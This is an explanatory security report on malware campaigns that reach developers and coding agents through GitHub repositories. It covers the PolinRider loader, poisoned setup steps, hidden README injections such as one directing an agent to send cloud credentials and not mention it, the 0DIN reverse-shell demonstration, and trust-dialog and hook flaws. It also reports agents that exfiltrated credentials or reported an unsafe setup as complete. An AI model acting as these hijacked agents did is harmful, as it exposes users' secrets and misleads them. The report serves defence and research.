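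### A Python loader steered through Ethereum

In November 2026, the security company SafeDep reported a new PolinRider loader, written in Python, in 375 public repositories. The loader is 58 lines long and uses only Python's standard library, according to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026). A reviewer therefore won't find an unfamiliar dependency. The attackers put the loader either in a small `utils` folder of helper code or in `conftest.py`, pytest's configuration file.

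Code in the utils folder does nothing until another file imports it, so the attackers also have to add import lines to a file that starts the program, where a reviewer could spot them. Code in conftest.py doesn't need them because pytest loads the file automatically. Reviewers may also read test code less carefully because it usually isn't shipped to users. A careful newcomer often runs a project's tests before changing anything, which in this case starts the malware.

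The loader looks up an Ethereum wallet and finds the newest transaction the wallet sent to itself. It decodes the data attached to that transaction as JavaScript and runs it with Node.js. That code reads a second wallet, whose transactions contain the encoded internet address of the attackers' current server, and downloads the next stage from there. SafeDep didn't capture the final stages, but earlier versions of the campaign installed an infostealer.

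Taking down the server interrupts the attack only until the attackers publish a new address in another transaction. They have used five server addresses since September 2026, according to ThreatRoundup.

This method also helps defenders. The first wallet's address is written in the loader, so they can search public code for it. They can also watch the wallets to learn each new server address when the attackers publish it. SafeDep warns, however, that a request to one of the public services the loader uses to read Ethereum isn't by itself a sign of infection.

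### Counting repositories, accounts and victims

The security company Apiiro has published the largest count of PolinRider infections, at least 7,609 repositories owned by 2,330 accounts. The attackers infected 2,040 of those repositories, more than a quarter, between 27 October and 6 November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Infected repositories | Accounts that own them |
|---|---|---|---|
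| 8 March | OpenSourceMalware | 675 | 352 |
| Late March | Trend Micro | Over 750 | Not given |
| 11 April | OpenSourceMalware | 1,951 | 1,047 |
| 9 July | OpenSourceMalware | 4,367 | 2,152 |
| November | Apiiro | At least 7,609 | 2,330 |
| November | SafeDep, Python loader only | 375 | 260 |

Trend Micro counted repositories by scanning public code hosting sites for a short string at the start of the JavaScript loader. Some of the repositories it found belonged to victims and others to the attackers, and the company couldn't always tell which. The strongest evidence of hijacking was the commit-rewriting script, which the attackers had left in at least 101 repositories. OpenSourceMalware also found that script in 101 repositories, very likely many of the same ones. The counts in the table overlap, so adding them would count many repositories more than once.

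OpenSourceMalware also searches for fixed pieces of the attackers' code. In April, its researchers checked a random sample of 36 new results and found the code in all of them. This is good evidence that the repositories contained the malware, but not of how the malware got there. The totals are probably too low because GitHub's code search leaves out forks unless the user asks for them and covers only a project's default branch, usually the main version. It also can't find repositories that their owners have deleted or made private.

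None of these figures is a count of victims. The number of accounts comes closest to the number of hijacked developers, since one developer can own many repositories (in July, one account had 25). About 90% of the accounts in that search belonged to individuals and the rest to organisations, which may each have many developers. Some accounts may belong to the attackers. The figures also leave out everyone who cloned and ran an infected project, and the number of those people would best show how far the attack has spread.

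### When the author, account and history are all genuine

Checking a repository's history and contributors would have helped against many of the fake exploits, but it is much less useful against PolinRider. Snyk, for example, gives this common advice and recommends being careful with projects that have a short history or only one contributor. Some of the repositories in OpenSourceMalware's July search, however, date back to 2017, and their owners are real developers who had worked on them honestly for years.

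A known author, an old account and a normal history are therefore weak evidence that a project is safe. A familiar name is also weak evidence that a pull request is safe. In a separate campaign, attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

Signed commits are better evidence because the author's computer calculates the signature from the commit's contents and a private key, so any change to the commit makes the signature invalid. Trend Micro points out that the attackers' script can't forge a signature, but it may not need to. Many developers have Git sign every commit automatically with a key stored on their computer, and the attackers amend the commit on that same computer, so Git may sign the altered version too. A key on a separate device that the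 developer has to touch for each signature would make this much harder. Signatures also don't help in projects where unsigned commits are normal.

Packages can have a similar signed record, called provenance, which shows which repository and build system produced them. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised npm release, from another campaign, that had valid provenance. Valid provenance therefore doesn't show that a package's code is safe.

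Project owners can block force pushes, which stops the attackers from replacing old commits on the hosting site. The attackers could still add the loader in a new commit, though that would be easier to notice. If they control an owner's account, they may also be able to remove the block. Requiring a second person to approve every change protects better, but developers who work alone can't do this.

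A force push also appears in GitHub's activity log, which is separate from the commit history and records when the push actually happened. OpenSourceMalware recommends checking this log and the release dates. An unexpected force push warrants a closer look, but honest developers also force-push to tidy up their work. Testing the project on an automated build server is less informative, because the trojan that Trend Micro analysed doesn't run when it detects one.

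Comparing the project with an earlier copy can reveal the loader. If someone cloned the project before the attack, Git reports a forced update when they fetch the latest version. Comparing the two versions shows the added code, but they have to scroll far to the right to see it. Gridinsoft's *Malware Modified Your Git Commits?* also suggests comparing the project with a trusted release and a known-good lock file.

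Newcomers have no earlier copy of their own to compare with the repository. They may be able to use an npm or PyPI release instead, but Go and Packagist publish from the repository itself, so a new version there may have no independent copy. An older copy may also be infected, since PolinRider may have started as early as February 2025. Even after a cleanup, an infected copy can remain on another branch or in a forgotten folder. In an episode of OpenSourceMalware's online show, Paul McCarty warned that old, abandoned source code tends to get back into a project's main version.

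## What happens when a coding agent is told to get a project running

The PolinRider loader in conftest.py starts when pytest runs, whether a person or a coding agent typed the command. Most other attacks on developers work the same way, because they depend on what a package manager, build tool or test program does with a file. Using an agent changes who decides to run the command and how much of the project anyone has read by then.

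### What carries over from a person to an agent

Attackers posing as recruiters only need their flattery to persuade the candidate, not the agent. A candidate who asks an agent to run the project has done what the attackers wanted. Candidates in a hurry may be especially likely to do so, since delegating the setup is the quickest way to start the exercise.

Delegating also hides some of the warning signs from the agent. A supposed recruiter on LinkedIn asked Roman Imankulov, a Python developer, to review a malicious repository, and he grew suspicious within the first few messages. An agent started in the project folder doesn't see those messages unless the user shares them. If the user types only "get this running", the agent can't know whether the project came from a stranger or from the user's own team.

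Cloning is as harmless for an agent as for a person. An agent that works in a terminal also won't trigger tasks set to run when VS Code opens the folder, because it doesn't open the editor. But a user who wants all of an agent's features inside VS Code has to trust the folder first, which also lifts the restrictions on the project's tasks and settings. Some agents also read agent-specific configuration files, which can start commands without the model deciding to run them.

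A coding agent runs the same install command as a developer would, with the same rights, so npm or pip does the same things. Bagmar and Saraf point out that the agent's process inherits the developer's full environment, including API keys, cloud credentials and Git settings. An agent with permission to run npm commands could presumably also approve the install scripts that npm v12 holds back, especially if the install fails without them.

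An agent may also take more of the steps that can run a project's code. A person might install the dependencies, look around and start the program the next day. Bagmar and Saraf asked the agent in their test to read the project files, install everything and check the result by importing the main module, a normal request that also runs some of the project's code. How much of the project runs depends on the task, and Zhu and colleagues found that the risk differs a good deal between building a project, running its tests and fixing a bug.

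Once the project's code is running, the model has no further part in the attack. *LivePI* (2026), a set of tests for agents that read untrusted material, includes a repository disguised as a developer toolkit. Its helper files hide harmful code in functions named as if they checked for a new version or repaired cache permissions, and the code runs when a program imports those files. *LivePI* classes this attack as "code-centric rather than prompt-centric". A prompt-injection filter doesn't catch it, because the attacker gains control through the code and doesn't need to manipulate the model.

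The theft is the same too if the agent works on the developer's own machine. Even if the attackers' server selects victims by IP address, as Slow Pisces' server probably did, the agent's request would come from the developer's address. An agent working on a rented machine elsewhere exposes whatever that machine holds, which may be much less than a laptop holds but usually includes some way to access the user's code.

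### A missing pause and an extra reader

The harness and its settings determine whether a user must approve a command before it runs. In Bagmar and Saraf's account of the four harnesses they tested, Claude Code shows the user each command and waits for approval, while the command-line versions of Copilot, Codex and Cursor run commands immediately if the user starts them with that option. None of the four automatically checked whether a package was genuine or came from a trusted server, which left those checks to the model or to a user who was still watching.

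The lost pause matters most when the sign of trouble is in the command, such as a misspelled package or a strange web address. It matters much less for the ferry dashboard. Ines would have learned nothing from studying the start command, because it didn't name the file that contained the loader. For the same reason, a harness that asks for approval protects users less than it seems to. The user approves "npm install" or "make setup" without being shown what the command will set off. After a dozen such requests, many users probably stop reading them.

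A coding agent may also spot malicious code that a bored reader would miss. Imankulov found that reviewing the code with a read-only agent, one that can't change or run anything, was more productive than reading it himself. The attackers had disguised the backdoor as a beginner's sloppy code, but the agent flagged it within seconds. David Dodda's agent also flagged the malicious code in his interview project. Imankulov admits that on a more tired or rushed day he could easily have run the install command before thinking it through.

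Both developers had asked for a review, though. An agent told to get a project running may or may not read the code first. Bagmar and Saraf's transcripts show both outcomes on the same test project, whose README directed the install to an untrusted server. When Claude Opus 4.8 refused, it had downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It reported that the package "scans your environment variables for anything containing KEY, TOKEN, or SECRET". In a run that failed the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed the package without opening it, noted which server it had come from and reported that the setup was complete.

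A model can read the files and still misjudge them. Another of Bagmar and Saraf's projects had a Makefile that switched pip to a different settings file, which added the attacker's server. According to the README, "make setup" was required and installing by hand would fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the settings file, often quoted the server's address, and mistook it for the company's internal infrastructure. Opus followed the chain from the Makefile to the server, found that the server offered a package with an impossibly high version number, and unpacked the package to confirm what it did. Many human developers would have made Haiku's mistake, since companies do run internal servers like this.

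Asking the agent for a security check helps, but it doesn't guarantee safety if the agent can still run commands. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes agents that were told only to test a library's security and ran a malicious script because the library's README recommended it.

There is also some evidence that a model's safety training has the most effect at the start of a task. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 computer tasks in which the user's request was harmless and the danger lay in the surroundings or the outcome. The agents' safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely later. When the researchers reworded the requests to be openly malicious, the agents carried out far fewer of them. This is discouraging for project setup, which is a long task that starts with an innocent request. But the agents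 operated a desktop by looking at screenshots, and the best models tested were from late 2025, so the result may not hold for current coding agents.

### Why the agent can't just ignore the repository's instructions

An agent that summarises email can treat the messages only as material to summarise and never follow instructions in them. This rule is simple and makes clear what the agent should do, though it is hard to enforce. If someone emails to ask for the user's passwords, the agent should ignore the request or mention it in the summary.

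A rule against following strangers' instructions would make an agent useless for setting up projects, because the user wants it to find and follow the project's instructions. An agent hasn't done its job if it ignores a README that says to install the dependencies and run an initialisation command. It could work out the steps from the code instead, but it would still be relying on something a stranger wrote.

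*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Trusted Executor Dilemma. It argues that agents carry out malicious instructions in documentation because they can't distinguish them from honest setup guidance, and that this results from designing agents to follow instructions rather than from a fixable bug. "Can't" is too strong, since Opus did distinguish them in some of Bagmar and Saraf's runs. But it did so by working out what the commands would do, and it couldn't have done so from the README's wording alone.

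A narrower rule, to follow only instructions that belong to the task, would stop the crudest attacks. Kao and colleagues rewrote a request to upload a private file as security advice about backups, as a suggestion to sync the team's files, and as company policy. None of these has much to do with installing software, so a careful agent has grounds to refuse them all. But an attacker can get around the rule by choosing a step that legitimate projects also need, such as downloading a settings file, adding a package server or running a setup script.

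Limiting the agent to instructions that a human reader can see would exclude hidden comments, but an attacker who controls the project can write the instruction in visible text. Human readers don't reliably notice visible instructions either. In a small study by Kao and colleagues, none of the 15 participants detected the injected instructions. Agents may also follow links from the README to other pages, so an instruction can be several clicks away from anything a reviewer of the repository would open.

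### Hijacked agents and poisoned setup steps

Attackers can plant an instruction that makes the agent do something the user never asked for, or they can give the project an ordinary setup step that has a malicious effect when the agent runs it. The two attacks call for different protection.

In a hijacking described in Mitiga's *The Take-Home Test* (2026), a developer opened a fake interview project in Cursor, with commands set to run without approval, and asked, "How do I run this project locally?" The README contained a comment that GitHub doesn't display. It instructed a "setup-assistant" to read the user's Amazon credentials, pass details of the account to a tool the project supplied, and not mention the step. According to Mitiga, the agent collected and sent the credentials in under two minutes, using only ordinary developer tools. The account is hard to check because Mitiga names neither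 the victim nor the repository, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

The attack worked only because a model read the comment and acted on it, sending cloud credentials to a stranger even though running a web application locally doesn't require that. The comment would not have harmed a person who followed the visible README, or a user whose agent recognised it as an attack.

A poisoned setup step can work without prompt injection. The agent follows the README's instruction to run a script, and the script installs malware. The repository doesn't need any text aimed at a model, because the user has already told the agent to follow the documentation. Attackers used such projects against developers before coding agents existed, and the same projects work unchanged against developers who now use agents. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could therefore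 infect its user's machine by carrying out the task.

Some cases fall in between, such as a visible line in the README that asks everyone to upload a log file that happens to contain passwords, which could fool both people and agents. It is still useful to ask whether a person following the same documentation would also have been infected. If so, protecting the model against injected instructions won't solve the problem.

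### The 0DIN demonstration

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated a poisoned setup step on Claude Code in June 2026, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They are researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI (The Decoder, *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*), where researchers report security flaws.

Their repository contained a project called Axiom, presented as a tool for deploying software. The documentation gave two commands for first-time setup, one to install the dependencies and one to initialise Axiom, and said that nothing else would work until the user had initialised it. Many legitimate tools need a step like this, for instance to create a settings file.

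The package enforced the rule by stopping with an error if someone tried to use it too early, and the error message included the initialisation command. Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to get the project running. It read the files, installed the dependencies, tried to use the program and got the error. It then ran the command in the message, as most developers would have done.

That command started a shell script in the repository. The script looked up a DNS text record, where the researchers had stored an encoded command, and ran whatever came back. The decoded command opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the developer's machine. The terminal showed two status lines, one about Axiom initialising and one about the environment being ready.

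An attacker would then have had the developer's access to the machine, including every key in its environment. They could also have installed a backdoor before closing the connection and changed the payload for the next victim by editing the DNS record.

Hall and Engelbrecht write that the reverse shell was three steps removed from anything Claude Code evaluated: an error message, a script and a DNS record. This explains well why the attack worked. Their claim that the repository contained no malicious code, and that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch it, is less convincing. The payload was elsewhere, but the script contained a line that fetched text from the internet and executed it as a command, which is what a loader does. Few legitimate setup scripts do this with a DNS record, so a reviewer or an agent that opened the script would have had good reason to stop.

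They also call the attack indirect prompt injection, and the press followed them. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* refers to indirect prompts hidden in the repository. But the documentation and the error message were ordinary text for developers, and would have had the same effect on a developer. Nothing in the published files was hidden or addressed to a model. The label is defensible, since the text did lead a model to act for the attacker, but it may lead people to look for the wrong defence.

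The demonstration shows little more than that the attack can work. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many times they tried it, how often it succeeded or which model Claude Code was using. They also describe the setup step as pre-authorised, whereas a user who had to approve each command would at least have seen the initialisation command before it ran. Most importantly, they didn't compare the agent with a person. A person who followed the documentation would have run the same command, probably without seeing the error, and would have been infected too, so the demonstration gives no reason to think that the user would have been safer without the agent.

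One of Bagmar and Saraf's tests helps explain why Claude Code may have trusted the error message. Their project also produced an error that suggested a command, which would install a package. Every combination of harness and model refused, including those with Claude Code. The transcripts show agents noticing that the package was in neither the README nor the project's dependency list. In Axiom, the documentation and the error message agreed. Agents seem fairly good at noticing an instruction that conflicts with the rest of a project, but an attacker who writes the whole project can make everything in it consistent. The comparison is loose because the two commands did different things and the model 0DIN used is unknown.

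### AI-directed text in two million READMEs

Hijacking instructions are easy to demonstrate, but until recently there was little evidence of how often real repositories contain them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched for them in the READMEs of GitHub's two million most-starred repositories, collected in June 2026. They looked for text that an agent receives but GitHub doesn't show to a human reader, such as comments, invisible characters and white letters on a white background.

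Researchers found hidden text in 102,355 READMEs, or 5.1% of those they checked. Most projects have innocent reasons for it. After removing duplicates and very short pieces, the researchers had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether each remaining piece could steer an agent, regardless of its author's intent. The model flagged text in 1,864 repositories.

The researchers had told the model to be inclusive, and when they checked its results by hand, 94% of the flagged repositories contained nothing aimed at agents. Almost a thousand had tags left by documentation tools or notices not to edit an automatically generated file. Most of the others had notes to human editors or disabled text. That left 107 repositories, about one in 19,000.

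The model had also labelled each piece as malicious, self-serving, anti-AI or operational. Nakibly and Babo don't publish totals for those labels, but they used roughly equivalent categories in the hand review.

| Category after hand review | Nearest label from the model | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a visitor's agent | Malicious | 4 |
| Steering what an agent writes, usually for the project's benefit | Self-serving | 80 |
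| Restricting agents, exposing them or asking them to identify themselves | Anti-AI | 23 |
| Coordinating the project's own agents | Operational | 0 |

Much of the self-serving text is mild. Some READMEs contain instructions for agents to load the project's documentation, which a user might well want. One contains instructions, written in invisible characters, for language models to praise every commit by a particular contributor and keep the instructions secret.

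The four attacks include only two distinct ones, each found in a repository and in a renamed copy of it. The first is an encoded message, added by the project's own lead developer, that tells language models to ignore their previous instructions and buy a cryptocurrency token. The second is in the README of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an AI model, and tells coding agents to download the files, launch a container and train the model "without asking the user for confirmation". Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack because it removes a human check. It might equally be a developer's careless attempt at convenience, since the steps appear to be ones a user of the project would want. If so, the search found only one clear attack in two million READMEs.

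Attackers may not put such text in popular projects, so the researchers also checked 250,000 repositories created in one week of October 2026, with no minimum number of stars. They found no attacks there either, but they flagged text with a newer, stricter model, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

They found more attacks in issues and pull requests, 43 in about 143 million items, including comments. Anyone can open an issue on someone else's project, whereas a README attack requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's users, or someone who has taken over the maintainer's account. More than half targeted an agent that the project ran, for example to sort new bug reports, and the most common aim was to steal that agent's credentials. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five current models, four never complied and the fifth, a small, fast one, complied with eight. These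 attacks are mainly a problem for maintainers, but an agent that searches a project's issues for help with a failed install could come across one.

The study is weak evidence of how often repositories infect people who run them, because it covers only hidden text and leaves out visible instructions, program code and the files that configure agents. It wouldn't have counted Axiom, whose documentation was in plain view, or a repository with PolinRider's loader in conftest.py and an honest README. Apiiro counted more than 7,600 repositories infected by PolinRider. That count comes from a different search, so the rates aren't comparable, but the gap between the two results is very large. For now, an agent told to get a stranger's project running seems much more likely to encounter ordinary malware than a hidden message written for it.

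## Repository files that configure coding agents, and attacks that used them

A repository can contain files that configure coding agents. *Caught in the Hook*, a report for the security company Check Point (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), explains that teams add these files so that everyone who clones the project gets the same setup. Anyone who can change the repository can change them, and reviewers rarely check them as carefully as program code because they look like harmless settings.

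### Text for the model and settings for the harness

Instruction files hold advice that a team would otherwise have to repeat in every request, such as which command runs the tests. Common names are AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, and Cursor reads rules from .cursor/rules. The harness adds the text of these files to the model's context. A skill is a set of instructions for a specific kind of task, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic describes skills as giving Claude "additional instructions and executable commands".

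Other files contain settings that the harness carries out itself. A tool-server file, such as .mcp.json, lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set point, such as the start of a session or after every edit. Developers use hooks to format code, for instance, or to block changes to sensitive files. The harness runs the hook every time, whereas a model may not follow an instruction to do the same thing.

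The same reliability makes hooks useful to attackers. Suppose the ferry dashboard had come with an instruction in CLAUDE.md to run a "timetable sync" script first. The model might have opened the script, recognised the loader and refused to run it. If the attacker had put the same command in a session-start hook, the harness would have run it before Ines typed her first request, however careful the model was.

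| What the repository contains | Typical location | What acts on it | Can a careful model prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, .cursor/rules | The model | Yes, by not following them |
| Skill | .claude/skills | The model, which may run the skill's scripts | Yes, if it checks the scripts first |
| Pre-approved tools | .claude/settings.json | The harness, once the model decides to use the tool | Yes, by not using the tool |
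| Tool servers | .mcp.json, .vscode/mcp.json | The harness | No |
| Hooks | .claude/settings.json, .gemini/settings.json | The harness | No |
| Environment variables | .claude/settings.json | The harness and the programs it starts | No |

Hooks also undermine the precaution Imankulov and Dodda took when they had an agent review the code. If their interview projects had contained a hook that runs when a session starts, trusting the folder and starting the agent could have been enough to run the malware. Restricting the model to reading files wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the model doesn't run the hook.

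As early as July 2025, the blog post *Weaponizing AI Assistants* described an attempt to use an instruction file to make Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, run a harmful command. The first version failed, so the blogger asked Gemini to improve the wording, and the file worked after some further editing.

Two months later, *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents without naming them, because the vendors were still fixing the flaws. In one scenario, a malicious workspace, the attacker controls the files in the project folder. The attacker could use instruction files to add text to the model's context in all eight agents, and seven of them didn't notify the user. By combining several kinds of weakness, the researchers ran commands of their choice on five of the agents without approval.

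Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a malicious workspace starts from a strong position, since a malicious project can often do harm without an agent. Agent files mainly let the attacker act sooner, before the user has built or started anything.

### Commands that ran before or despite a trust prompt

Claude Code shows a trust dialog when someone starts it in a new folder. In 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported three flaws in how it handled a project's settings before and after the user answered that dialog. Two of the flaws allowed commands to run, and The Hacker News (2026) gives each of those a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

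The researchers began with a hook that opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless test. The calculator opened as soon as they accepted the dialog. They had expected a second prompt, because the dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission" and Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command.

Anthropic responded with a dialog that warned about commands in .mcp.json. Donenfeld and Vanunu then found two settings that let a project approve its own MCP servers. When they added these settings and started Claude Code, the calculator opened on top of the dialog before they answered it.

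They also found a way to steal the user's API key, which identifies the user to Anthropic and determines who pays. A project could change the address that Claude Code sent requests to, and Claude Code sent several, each containing the key, before the user answered the dialog. Someone with the key could run up charges or access files that the victim's colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic's service doesn't let anyone download uploaded files, but the researchers asked Claude to make a copy, which they could download.

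A similar mistake came to light in March 2026. The blogger Crosley explains that Claude Code read a project's settings before it checked whether the user trusted the folder. A project could therefore select a permission mode that stopped the trust dialog from appearing.

Cursor had a simpler problem. It left Workspace Trust off by default. When Oasis Security reported this in September 2025, Cursor replied that users could turn the feature on. A year later it was still off by default, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*, which warns that Restricted Mode breaks the editor's AI features and recommends a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. Anyone who wants Cursor's agent to check a suspicious project therefore has to run it outside Restricted Mode.

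Cursor also ran hooks written for Claude Code. Before version 3.0.0, it could run commands from a project's .claude/settings.local.json file whenever its agent finished a turn, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48124*, an entry in a Croatian database of security flaws. A Cursor user who had never installed Claude Code would have had little reason to check that file.

Another flaw affected Cursor on Windows and didn't involve the agent. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how Cursor looked for the Git program in the project folder. If an attacker had put a malicious git.exe there, Cursor ran it at startup and at regular intervals afterward.

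| Flaw | Condition | Effect | Fix | Default since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, hooks | User accepts a vague trust dialog | Project's commands run without another question | Clearer warning, August 2025 | Hooks wait for the trust dialog |
| Claude Code, tool servers | User starts it in the folder | Project's commands run before the user answers | Servers wait for approval, September 2025 | Separate approval prompt, which some sessions skip |
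| Claude Code, server address | User starts it in the folder | Attacker receives the API key | No requests before the user answers, December 2025 | Requests wait for the trust dialog |
| Claude Code, permission mode | User starts it in the folder | Trust dialog doesn't appear | Version 2.1.53, March 2026 | An extra warning, with "No, exit" preselected |
| Cursor, folder-open tasks | User opens the folder | Project's commands run without a prompt | None; users can turn on Workspace Trust | Workspace Trust still off |
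| Cursor, Claude hooks | Agent finishes a turn | Project's commands run without separate approval | Version 3.0.0 | Fixed behaviour in current versions |
| Cursor on Windows, Git | User opens the folder | A program in the project runs repeatedly | August 2026; update to 3.13.25 or later | Cursor ignores copies of Git in the folder |

Anthropic was still moving actions behind the trust dialog in late 2026. According to its changelog for 30 October, a code-review command now checks whether the user trusts the folder before running Git. A week later, Anthropic made a similar change for extra folders that a user adds to a session, so Claude Code now registers a folder's plugin sources only after the user trusts that folder.

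### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

These fixes mostly make the harness wait for the user's answer, but they don't settle what the user has agreed to. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published a demonstration called TrustFall, in which a project contained an MCP server and the settings to approve it. The server started as soon as the user accepted Claude Code's trust dialog, without any action by the model, and it had the user's full access to the machine. The project needed only two small settings files, because the attacker could put the whole malicious program inside the command that started the server.

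Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, Anthropic considers the dialog to be the security boundary for all of a project's settings, and accepting it to be consent to whatever they contain. A command breaks that boundary if it runs before the user answers, as some earlier ones did, but not if it runs after the user accepts. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic gave other researchers similar answers and called one widespread weakness in how MCP servers start "expected".

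Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) takes much the same position on the git.exe flaw. Under Cursor's "shared responsibility model", customers decide which repositories, rules and tools to bring into their environment. Cursor therefore ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty, but it still fixed the flaw in August. It also admitted that it had been slow to reply to the researcher. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replies that running code silently when someone opens a repository crosses a boundary that software should enforce.

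The vendors have a reasonable case. Teams want new colleagues to get a project's tools without approving each one, and the project can run its own code anyway once the user builds it. The harness can't determine whether a repository's author is honest, so a person has to decide whether to trust the author.

Adversa doesn't dispute where Anthropic drew the boundary, but objects that users can't give informed consent because the dialog doesn't tell them what will run. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that .mcp.json could execute code, and the user could trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. The version Adversa tested had neither the warning nor that option. Its dialog contained the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a statement that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". An MCP server can also read files outside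 that folder, such as SSH keys and other projects.

Adversa also points out that Anthropic treats a comparable setting more strictly. Claude Code shows a separate red warning if a project tries to turn off permission prompts for Claude's own tools, but it showed no second warning when a project approved its own MCP servers. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system and that the red warning is an additional layer of protection.

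Adversa compared the terminal versions of four agents and found that all of them could start a project's MCP servers once the user accepted the trust prompt. All four preselected the option to trust.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name |

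Alex Polyakov of Adversa told Help Net Security that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code behaves the same way but shows different approval messages. Microsoft advises users in its documentation to review a repository's MCP settings before trusting it. This is good advice, but a user in a hurry is unlikely to have read it.

Adversa is right about the wording, because someone who only wants to ask an agent what a project does could easily accept the prompt without realising that the project's programs are about to start. A better prompt would help that person, but it wouldn't protect everyone. An attacker chooses the names in Gemini's list and can call a server "linter". According to Datadog Security Labs, OpenAI's Codex also requires users to review the exact definition of each command hook before it can run, though not the contents of any file that the hook starts. Codex doesn't require this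 second review for a project's MCP servers, which start before the user's first request.

Anthropic's argument is weakest when nobody sees the dialog. Many teams use an official GitHub Action to run Claude Code on automated servers that check each proposed change. Claude Code can't show a dialog there, and the Action turns on the project's MCP servers automatically. If a team has set up the Action to process strangers' pull requests, a request that adds an .mcp.json file could therefore run a program on the automated server. Adversa demonstrated this on its own test repository, where the program sent the server's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address. A team with this setup has chosen to run an agent on strangers' code, but it would need to know that the Action turns on MCP servers by default to understand the risk.

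### Miasma's planted files

In June 2026, attackers used agent settings on a large scale. Their malware was Miasma, the worm that reached Microsoft's repositories that month. It steals credentials and uses them to infect more repositories.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) begins with one open-source developer. On 3 June, the attackers pushed the same commit to five of the developer's repositories within 49 seconds. The best known was mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on websites, with 1,225 stars. The commit's message was about updating dependencies, but it didn't update any. It added a 4.3 MB malicious script and five ways to start it:

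- a hook that runs when someone starts Claude Code in the folder
- an identical hook for Gemini CLI
- a Cursor rule that tells the agent to run the script to set up the project
- a VS Code task that runs when someone opens the folder
- a test command in package.json that runs the script instead of any tests

Only the Cursor rule depends on a model following an instruction. The rule describes the script as "required for proper IDE integration and dependency setup", and an honest project might contain a similar instruction. A model could have refused to follow it, but SafeDep doesn't report whether any did. The other four triggers would have worked with any model, and the last two don't need an agent.

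SafeDep writes that the script runs with "no further interaction" once someone opens the folder in VS Code or starts Claude Code in it. That claim is too strong for someone who has just cloned the project, because VS Code had turned automatic tasks off by default in February and Claude Code shows its trust dialog in new folders. It is probably more accurate for existing contributors, because Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code saves the user's trust decision for each folder. A contributor who had trusted the project months earlier might have downloaded the new hook and seen no dialog.

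The script decrypts an infostealer and runs it with Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which the script downloads if necessary. The infostealer looks for keys to cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uploads them to public GitHub repositories that the attackers created. SafeDep identified the infostealer as Miasma because its loader closely matched earlier samples, but didn't repeat the full analysis. The attackers ran a parallel campaign on npm with 57 malicious packages.

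A GitHub search found 123 repositories with the Claude Code and Gemini hooks, owned by dozens of accounts. When SafeDep checked them again on 11 June for a follow-up report, 86 (70%) were still infected, including a bank's website and university students' coursework. Owners had cleaned 21, most of which belonged to Microsoft or a few attentive developers. The other 16 were disabled, deleted or private. A new search found more infections, which by coincidence brought the total back to 123, across 56 accounts and 665 branches.

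Miasma had added the script to every branch it could reach, but many owners had cleaned only the main branch. Of the 808 malicious commits SafeDep catalogued, 805 carried a real maintainer's name. Some commits were dated as early as 2013.

GitHub's logs later showed that the attackers had reached the developer's five repositories with an access token created in January. It was probably stolen through an infected dependency. The developer had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the January token still worked because he hadn't revoked the authorisation behind it.

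As with PolinRider, the number of infected repositories is a minimum. It is not known how many people Miasma infected or how often each of the five triggers fired. The Claude Code and Gemini hooks show that the attackers tried to exploit coding agents, but not how often they succeeded. The attackers may have planned to target more agents. According to Dataminr, 13 of the 15 tools targeted in code published online as Miasma's source are coding agents.

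### FakeGit's imitation skills and tool servers

Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign that lured people looking for agent tools. Island, which sells a secure web browser to companies, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from about 6,600 accounts. FakeGit is separate from PolinRider, although Apiiro's count for that campaign is similar. FakeGit's operators copied or invented projects and published them from accounts that often imitated real developers.

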